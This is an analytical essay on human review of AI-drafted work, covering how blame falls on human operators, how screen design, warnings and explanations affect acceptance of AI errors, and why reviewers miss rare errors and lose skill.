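In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

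Air France Flight 447 is one of Elish's cases. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out how the automation had reduced their practice and then left them to fly by hand in an emergency.

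The loan experiments show how easily this could happen in an office. Participants assigned more of the responsibility to an employee who worked with an AI, even though they had no evidence against that employee. An investigator with the same instinct might blame the reviewer who signed off without asking how many drafts the reviewer had to approve that day.

How much people see the user as a cause also depends on who else is in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft and the user as less of one than in the earlier version, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A company that investigates an error without mentioning the AI's supplier could blame its own employee too much.

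### Naming one accountable person

A common remedy is to put one person's name on each piece of AI work. In a typical version, from the tianpan.co blog post *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a human must explicitly approve any high-stakes or irreversible action before it happens, and the system logs who approved it and when. The post also recommends showing approvers how confident the AI is, so that they can't later say they didn't know it might be wrong.

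The case for naming a person as the owner of the work is fairly good. If responsibility can shift to software that nobody can punish, naming an owner helps keep it with a person. For example, a manager who has to sign for the budget can't as easily treat it as ALEX-3's responsibility. Owners also learn in advance that the work is theirs, which is one of the conditions under which accountability helps.

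The objection is that naming a responsible person lets a company know whom to blame but doesn't help that person find the error. Tetlock and Mellers make a version of this point with signal detection theory. When the evidence for two possibilities overlaps, analysts will make mistakes however much pressure they are under, and pressure may only change which mistakes they make. For reviewers, it would change the criterion (how readily they flag an error) but not sensitivity (how well they distinguish errors from correct work).

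A change in criterion can still be useful. The manager who caught 4 of 10 errors and wrongly flagged 2 of 90 correct lines could object more readily and, with the same sensitivity, catch 6 errors with about 6 false alarms, or 8 errors with about 16. For a budget, that might be a good trade. But nervous owners could also protect themselves by questioning everything or passing the work to somebody else, as many managers did in the chart companies.

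Sensitivity isn't fixed in document review either, because a manager can open the ledger, whereas an intelligence analyst may have no way to learn what another government intends. The accountable students in the simulator had accurate gauges, and part of their improvement presumably came from looking at them. Accountability should improve detection when reviewers have neglected available evidence, but it can't do much for reviewers who lack access to the evidence or the skill or time to read it. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* makes a similar argument about workplaces with tight productivity targets, where careful scrutiny gives way to routine acceptance. Naming an owner under those conditions creates a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for errors they had little chance to catch.

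So naming an owner matters less than the conditions under which that person reviews the draft. The owner needs the source figures, enough time and the authority to reject the draft, and should know before starting that someone will ask how they checked it. The owner should not know what answer that person would prefer. A company could question owners about a random sample of documents, since questioning every approval would take nearly as long as reviewing the work again.

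Nobody seems to have tested this combination on AI-written documents. An experiment could give all managers the same drafts and the same time to check them. Some would only have to sign at the end, others would be told at the start that they will have to explain their checks, and the rest would have neither requirement. Counting correct and mistaken flags separately would show whether either requirement helped managers find errors or only made them more likely to object.

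## How the screen presents the AI's work

Even when a manager accepts full responsibility for a budget, the screen's designer decides whether the manager sees ALEX-3's figures before forming a view, what warning comes with them, and how much work it takes to reject one. Some of these choices have had larger effects on whether people accept an AI's wrong answers than role labels had in the manager experiment. Others mostly change how often people agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

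### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a figure before making their own estimate tend to start from that figure and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A manager who reads that travel will cost $80,000 might consider $70,000 but not $40,000, even if the ledger supports the lower figure. Asking for the manager's estimate before showing the figure should prevent this.

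Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the idea with 150 people in Spain, who judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. Participants read witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the statements. Half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their judgement before they saw the rating.

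In the last case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The gap shrank after the first group saw the rating, which was wrong. When both groups then confirmed or changed their answers, 43% of the first group and 34% of the second were right, a difference that could be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people in the first group who had been right abandoned their answer.

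Only 25 of the 150 participants fully adopted the AI's wrong rating. The published counts imply that another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. The AI's error mostly made people hedge, which a study that counted only agreement with the AI would have missed.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Judgements made before seeing the AI's wrong rating were about 10 points more accurate, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those made after. Once everyone had seen the rating, 31% of those who had judged first were right about all three of the AI's errors, compared with 30% of the others. The benefit may sometimes last, though. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people were most accurate when they judged before seeing an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their answer.

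Asking for a judgement first is more useful if the organisation keeps a record of it. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having another person or a committee examine any disagreement. Judging first would be difficult with a drafted budget, because a manager would practically have to write the whole budget to do it. The manager could note the expected totals for a few large lines before opening the draft, though this would protect only those lines.

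Anchoring can also make people object more. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated video advertisements that other AI systems had already checked for faults. When the AI's findings were on screen, one reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes. Two weeks later, with the findings hidden, the same reviewer did so in 19% of scenes from the same advertisements. The findings may have helped the reviewer notice real faults or led them to accept false alarms. The study had no independent record of the faults to show which.

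It also matters whether the AI recommends an action or only flags a risk. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI told them what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only displayed a flag, they kept their original, unbiased decisions. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes the flag as a sign that the system perceived a risk of violence. People who saw only the flag still had to work out what that risk meant for their decision.

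### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people before they can accept an answer, so that they think about it first. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried three versions with AI advice:

- On demand: the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
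- Update: the person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: the person spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

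| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on the same meals. Forcing also didn't improve results overall. When the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, by a rough calculation from these averages. If that difference is real, forcing made people reject some good advice.

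People may also dislike the interruption. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that the designs that most reduce overreliance tend to frustrate users. In the meal experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex but weren't significantly less willing to use them.

Forcing has had a mixed record since then. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition (those who don't much enjoy thinking hard). *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to AI in decisions, notes that forcing can even worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

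*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) found a possible reason why showing the AI's suggestion only on request works for some people. Participants chose suitable exercises for other people. When they had to request the suggestion, those with a low need for cognition did so only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Hiding a suggestion can therefore reduce overreliance simply because people never look at it, so they also miss good advice.

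Buçinca and colleagues then trained software to decide what help to show for each question. When the goal was to make people as accurate as possible, the software learned to withhold many of the AI's wrong suggestions. In an experiment with 964 people, this worked better than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. But the approach needs some signal of when the AI is likely to be wrong, and there may be none when the AI makes a confident mistake in a budget.

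### Warnings

A warning takes only a sentence to add and doesn't slow anyone down. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings on people who classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. The task was easy to do unaided. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all 10 samples of one type.

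Some people in the first experiment were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments used a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on the samples the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | People | With warning | Without warning | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20% wrong) | 175 | 13% | 29% | – |
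| 2 (general warning) | 198 | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 (general warning) | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning helped in the second experiment but had almost no effect when Vicente and Matute repeated it in the third. In the third, people who had read the warning still made eight times as many errors as those who worked without AI. An on-screen warning that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore poor evidence that people will catch those mistakes.

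Some participants in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, rather than that 20% were wrong. They gave the wrong answer for 20% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for participants who read the error rate. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors rather than accuracy, but this difference could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, over 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they guessed that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed many of its wrong suggestions. People can't tell which answer to doubt just from knowing how often an AI is wrong, so a manager who reads a general warning still has no reason to open one line of the ledger rather than another.

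People also kept making the AI's errors after it was switched off. Those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the same type of sample, compared with 15% for those with a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this lasting bias, because only the people without a warning did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI. But the groups with and without a warning didn't differ significantly, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion implies.

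More specific warnings may help more. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. That tradeoff would be worthwhile for a budget if checking a highlighted line took only a minute.

### Warmth and doubt in the AI's wording

Human-like wording can make an AI seem more reliable without making it more accurate. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design in language models, reports that emotive language and the word "I" make a model's output seem more credible and less risky. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people talk to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. People trusted a chatbot more when it was friendly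 and seemed to understand their point of view. Neither finding shows whether these features lead people to accept more wrong answers.

In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults which of two countries had the larger population. An AI then always recommended the country they had not chosen, so its advice was wrong whenever they had been right. For half the participants, the AI only recorded their answer and made its recommendation. For the other half, it also acknowledged their point of view and said their first choice was understandable.

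The warmer wording led people to abandon 32.3% of their correct answers, up from 24.2%. It also made them more willing to abandon wrong answers, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. People seem to have become more open to advice in general, with no sign that they got better or worse at judging it. They were answering from general knowledge, so the wording might have less effect on a manager who can look up the right figure. The warm messages were also longer and more personal, and the experiment can't separate the effects of warmth, length and personal tone.

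Human-like wording can also reduce overreliance when it expresses doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI. According to a summary of the paper, people relied less on wrong answers and were more accurate when the AI expressed uncertainty, particularly in the first person. Using "I" can therefore make an AI seem more credible in general and still help people doubt a particular answer. This is useful only if the AI expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

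People can interpret the same confidence label in different ways. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it showed how much of the answer was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A manager who assumed the same might see a "high confidence" label on a budget and not check the figures against the ledger.

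In their experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured only people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would have helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether giving an AI a name or a voice, with everything else unchanged, makes people accept more of its errors. People followed Sánchez Olszewski's human-like adviser less often, so designers shouldn't assume that every human-like feature increases reliance.

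### When explanations help

An explanation should help a reviewer find errors if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For a manager reviewing an expense report, a note that travel costs rose "because conferences resumed" sounds sensible, but the manager would have to rebuild the total to check the figure. A link to the three ledger lines that make up the total would be much more useful.

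Making the AI's work easy to check may not be enough, though. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could have compared the list with the picture and seen that it left out the main source of carbohydrates. Only 8% chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The others may have concentrated on the detailed comparison of replacements and never asked whether the AI had picked the right ingredient to replace.

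Explanations can also mislead people who think carefully about them. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants an explanation without a recommendation, so that they would have to reach their own conclusion. Among people with a low need for cognition, this improved learning but increased overreliance compared with showing both. When the AI was wrong, its explanation contained true but irrelevant facts. People may have studied these facts, learned something from them and still reached the wrong conclusion. Telling people to think harder therefore won't always prevent overreliance.

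Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that some measures meant to reduce overreliance increase it by making the AI seem better suited to the task than it is. *Who Does What?* likewise cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate how often a language model is right. But explanations seem to have little effect on average. Vicente and Matute cite a recent meta-analysis in which adding them did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

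Links to sources have a similar problem. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which people who checked the sources got better at telling when to rely on an AI, although they still accepted some wrong answers. In another study they cite, people often didn't open the links. Showing the relevant passage beside the claim, or in a menu that opens on the same page, should make checking easier. A budget, for example, could show last year's figure next to each new one.

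### Approval buttons

A screen can also make approving easier than objecting. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues describe a screen with one button to validate the system's rating and another to modify it. A second person must validate any change. Officials agreed with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high risk reoffended.

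The agreement rate covers all prisoners, while the 18% covers only those rated as high risk. Officials might have been right to accept most of the low ratings. The buttons may still discourage them from correcting the system, but testing this would require comparing the same decisions made on a different screen.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested more directly how the effort of objecting affects checking. Participants checked entries that an AI had made from companies' emission tables. Some only had to mark the wrong entries, while others also had to supply the correct value for each. Those who had to supply values missed more of the AI's errors, but they also marked fewer correct entries as wrong. They seem to have been more reluctant to object rather than less able to spot errors.

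Participants with a more favourable view of AI also missed more errors. But the AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no clear effect on how people checked the other seven, so they don't seem to have formed an early opinion of it and stopped checking.

The extra work is useful because somebody eventually has to find the right figure. But the screen could let a manager flag a doubtful total with one click, then return to it later or send it back for someone else to correct. This should produce more objections, including some mistaken ones. Permission prompts for AI agents have a related problem, because approving an action is usually the quickest way to let the agent continue.

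Replacing the "approve" button with an empty box may not make people form their own judgement if they have already seen the AI's answer. In the Spanish experiment, among people who saw the AI's wrong rating first, 34% gave the right answer when they could confirm or modify that rating. When the same people then had to enter their own judgement, with the rating no longer on the screen, 37% were right.

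Many writing tools let people accept all of the AI's suggestions at once. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for revising their writing and randomly assigned them to one of three designs. The first let students accept the suggestions as a batch, the second required them to accept or reject each one, and the third also required a short reason for each decision. This separates the effect of deciding case by case from the effect of giving reasons. However, the researchers looked only at how selective the batch group was overall, not at which suggestions it accepted, so the study can't show whether deciding case by case leads to better choices than batch acceptance.

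No experiment seems to have tested whether people let more errors through in finished office documents when "approve" is preselected than when they must make a judgement.

### Comparing the screen with the label

Only some of these results are comparable to those for role labels. The managers' recall is most comparable to how often people in the other experiments gave the right answer when the AI was wrong. The "AI employee" label lowered recall by less than half a point overall and by 7 points in the chart companies. In the other experiments, the general warning raised the rate of right answers when the AI was wrong by about 12 points in one experiment and 3 in the next. Forcing raised that rate by 19 points compared with an immediate suggestion and explanation, and warm wording lowered it by about 8.

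These numbers are a reason to change the screen before changing the label, but a redesigned screen would work less well on a budget than they suggest. In the tissue, meal and population experiments, people answered a series of separate questions, so unlike the managers they always knew where an error might be. Someone forced to pause over a question will at least consider it, but a manager forced to pause before signing a budget might never look at the line with the error.

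The trust ratings can't be compared with the advertising study's count of objections. Even the experiments that can be compared used different people and tasks, and none varied both the label and the screen. A company that wants managers to check ALEX-3's figures would probably do best to put the ledger beside the draft and make doubtful lines easy to flag, whatever it calls the software.

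## What happens to checking as AI errors become rare

Putting the ledger beside the draft makes checking quicker, but a manager may still stop checking if ALEX-3's budgets are nearly always right. AI models already make very few mistakes on some office tasks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, drafted 140 short financial briefs without an error. Someone who checks work like that will usually find nothing wrong, and it might be sensible to stop, depending on how often the AI errs, how much harm an error does and how likely the reviewer is to find one.

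### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose a manager can either check a draft or sign it unread. In a simple model, checking is worth the manager's time when:

p × d × L × s > c

- *p* is the share of drafts that contain an error
- *d* is the chance that checking finds the error
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through
- *s* is the share of that loss that the manager feels as their own, from 0 to 1
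- *c* is the cost of checking

Checking finds an error in p × d of the drafts. Each error found avoids a loss of L, of which the manager feels only the share s. Rearranging the formula gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile:

p = c ÷ (d × L × s)

These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose checking a budget takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and a missed error takes 500 minutes, about a working day, to fix. For a manager who feels the whole loss, the threshold is 5 ÷ (0.6 × 500 × 1), or 1.7%, so checking is worthwhile when more than about one budget in 60 contains an error.

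In the manager experiment, managers at the chart companies gave themselves 51% of the accountability under the "AI tool" label and about 42% under the "AI employee" label. If those percentages were values of s, the share of the loss people feel, the threshold would rise from 3.3% to 4.0%. The table shows the expected benefit of checking one budget, in minutes. Checking is worthwhile when the benefit is more than 5 minutes.

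| Budgets with an error | Whole loss felt (s = 1) | "AI tool" (s = 0.51) | "AI employee" (s = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 15.3 | 12.6 |
| 5% | 15 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 3.5% | 10.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 2% | 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The label changes the decision only when between 3.3% and 4.0% of the budgets contain an error. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, checking ends in every column. If these numbers are roughly right, better AI will reduce checking far more than the label will.

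When 2% of the budgets contain an error, the company would want the manager to check them because it bears the whole loss, but a manager who feels only half of that loss would rather not.

Accountability points are only a rough stand-in for s, because a manager could assign some accountability to ALEX-3 and still badly want to avoid a mistake. People also check work out of habit or professional pride, or because a rule requires it. The model is useful mainly for comparing the sizes of the effects.

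### Checking for longer or not at all

Real reviewers can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* models this by assuming that a reviewer finds a fixed share of the remaining errors in each extra minute. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it leads to 600 minutes of later work, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, about 4 minutes when 2% are wrong, and no time when fewer than 0.85% are wrong.

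In this model, the reviewer lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI errs in 10% of them or 2%. A better AI therefore saves time without improving the finished work, until it is so accurate that the reviewer can stop checking.

This assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes it errs in 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time needed to fix missed errors. A reviewer who overestimated the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes. So a manager who is unsure how good ALEX-3 is should probably check too much rather than too little.

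AI reviewers made the more serious mistake, checking too little, when the researcher misled them about the error rate. Their instructions said that 3% of the drafts were wrong, but the true figure was 30%. They looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when the instructions gave the true rate. The instructions also stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, so the AI reviewers may have followed the arithmetic more closely than people would.

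A manager can find out whether it is safe to stop checking by first checking many drafts. If none has an error, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts. Showing that the rate is below 1.7% would take about 180 budgets, all checked and all correct. The 140 correct briefs put the limit at 2.1%, so even that many would not be quite enough. The budgets would also need to be the same kind as those the manager plans to stop checking.

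### Fewer errors and far fewer catches

In the simple model, the detection rate is fixed, but people may get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In another invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts with at most one error each. As the number of errors falls from 200 to 20, the reviewer's chance of finding each error falls from 60% to 15%.

| | Frequent errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
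| Drafts with an error | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 3 |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 17 |
| Checking time per error caught | 42 minutes | 28 hours |

The finished work now contains 17 errors instead of 80, almost entirely because the AI makes fewer of them. Without any review, it would contain 20, so the reviewer spends 83 hours removing three.

This may be fine for ordinary mistakes. If the drafts are job descriptions and the errors are typos that someone can correct later, the company could cut most of the checking and use the time elsewhere. If each catch saves 500 minutes, the three catches save 1,500 minutes, but the checking takes 5,000. If the reviewer had still found 60% of the errors, the catches would have saved 6,000 minutes, and the checking would still have been barely worthwhile.

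The fall in errors is less reassuring if the remaining ones are more serious. If each of the 17 does about five times as much harm as each of the earlier 80, the company is no better off. That could happen if the AI's developers fix common, obvious mistakes first and leave the strange ones.

Errors that share a cause are another danger. A wrong exchange rate could appear in all 20 faulty budgets, and a reviewer who accepts it once will probably accept it every time. A software update could also break the AI, so that 200 drafts are wrong again. The company keeps review to catch this kind of failure, but a reviewer who still found only 15% of the errors would let 170 through, more than twice as many as before the AI improved.

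### People miss what they rarely see

Research on visual search gives a reason to expect the fall in detection. In these studies, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, and they miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

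Professionals are susceptible too. *The message matters* cites research that found the effect was a cause of missed cancers among expert mammogram readers in a clinical setting. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although the difficulty of their work must explain part of those rates.

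In Wolfe's experiment, detection fell from 93% to 70%, a much smaller drop than the one from 60% to 15% in the example. But people who review documents start from a lower detection rate. The managers caught about 41% of errors even when errors were common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A 15% detection rate for rare errors is therefore pessimistic but not implausible.

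*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible reasons for the effect. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before they report a target, or pay less attention to features that would lead them to it. A manager might likewise sign off after reading fewer lines, accept doubtful figures, or stop looking first at the lines where mistakes tend to occur.

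Many obvious remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, or when an eye tracker showed them the parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having a second person search produced mixed results.

Higher stakes may make people somewhat better at catching rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when some targets earned larger rewards than others. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. In the checking model, making an error ten times as harmful fully offsets making it ten times as rare, but people don't seem to balance the two so exactly.

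Paying reviewers to stay alert could also become expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. The checking model gives the same result. If errors become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the loss the manager feels from a missed error must be ten times larger for checking to be equally worthwhile.

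### Planting errors

Becker and colleagues had more success by adding targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. Students found more of these rare targets when the session included extra displays with known targets, followed by feedback. False alarms stayed below about 2%, so the students hadn't simply become more willing to report a T.

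Further experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, with or without feedback. People paid more attention to the features of the added targets but did not inspect more of the display, so the benefit was mostly limited to similar targets.

Many countries require airports to use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. A company could similarly plant errors in some of ALEX-3's budgets, as long as it removed them before anyone used the figures.

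The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones. Planting wrong totals might teach managers to check totals but not to notice a missing category of spending. Matching the experiment would also take many planted errors, because one group saw 50 added targets among 250 ordinary displays, which raised the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%. The benefit in practice is uncertain, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

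Managers might catch more budget errors if they were asked which line is most doubtful instead of whether there is an error. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that asked people which item in an image most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. This eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets, but it would be impractical at a busy airport because it produces a suspect in every image. When other researchers then asked people to decide whether the suspect was a real target, the tendency returned. A manager, however, can settle whether the doubtful line is wrong by looking it up in the ledger. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI-written documents.

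### Losing practice

People may also lose the skill they need to find errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation": automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then depends on those skills when something goes wrong. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) warns that news organisations risk repeating these ironies if they add human review without preserving the expertise it requires.

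Studies of colonoscopy give some evidence of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in a randomised trial of 685 patients, software that flags suspicious growths raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study of examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. That study only compared the two periods, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the fall. If routine AI use caused the fall, it made doctors somewhat worse at finding adenomas without AI.

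A manager who no longer prepares budgets could lose practice in the same way. Someone who has built a travel budget by hand knows roughly what flights cost and which expenses people forget. A new manager who has only approved ALEX-3's drafts may never learn this.

### Better AI, less effort

Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is one of the few to vary the AI's quality. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarizes the result as "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters. Perhaps they lost more by no longer applying their own knowledge because they had more of it to add.

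This supports the idea that people put in less effort when they expect the AI to be right. It doesn't mean companies should buy worse AI, because once an AI is accurate enough, following it without thought will on average give better results than working hard with a poor one.

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which a good AI gets worse. Participants first read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants only 81%, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict. As the AI got worse, they became more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working unaided.

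The unaided figures come from the half of participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's verdict. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. In the last block, when every verdict was wrong, their final answers were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the group that judged first to do better. The difference in that block could be chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that judging first protected anyone from the AI's errors.

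Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's. That would be a serious problem for oversight, because a reviewer who blames themselves for each disagreement will learn nothing about the system. In the example of the broken update, reviewers would also take longer to start catching more errors again.

The experiment doesn't show what happens after a long period of good performance, because the AI was 90% accurate for only ten recordings. A physician who had used it successfully for months might be slower to suspect it, or a sudden run of strange answers might stand out more against its good record.

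### Slow to change their minds

Whether people check an AI's work depends on how often they think it makes mistakes, and that belief tends to lag behind the evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI, whose accuracy differed between tasks, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

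For example, suppose a manager has seen 2 errors in 100 budgets from ALEX-3, and the next 10 budgets contain 2 more. If the manager counts all 110 equally, they should now expect errors in 3.6% of budgets. A manager who moves only half as far from 2% would expect 2.8%. With the 3.3% threshold from the "AI tool" column, only the first manager would start checking again.

That assumes the manager hears about the new errors. Someone who has stopped checking probably won't.

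Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If their final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This is reasonable if an AI that does well on one task tends to do well on others, but the AI's accuracy differed across these tasks. A manager who has seen ALEX-3 write flawless emails may trust its budgets too much.

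*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people responded only modestly to errors. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

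If bidders had expected the same success rate and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Their actual bids fell by 6 cents. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the bids also reflect doubts about their own ability.

Anthis and colleagues were surprised that errors on easy diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. When a person fails at something simple, others usually wonder what else is wrong. A manager who finds a silly mistake in ALEX-3's budget may not wonder this, even if the mistake is a sign of a deeper fault.

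### Where people and AI find more together

The best evidence that people and AI can find rare problems together comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The usual procedure detected cancer in only about 5 in 1,000 women, so these readers were looking for something rarer than the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts.

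The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
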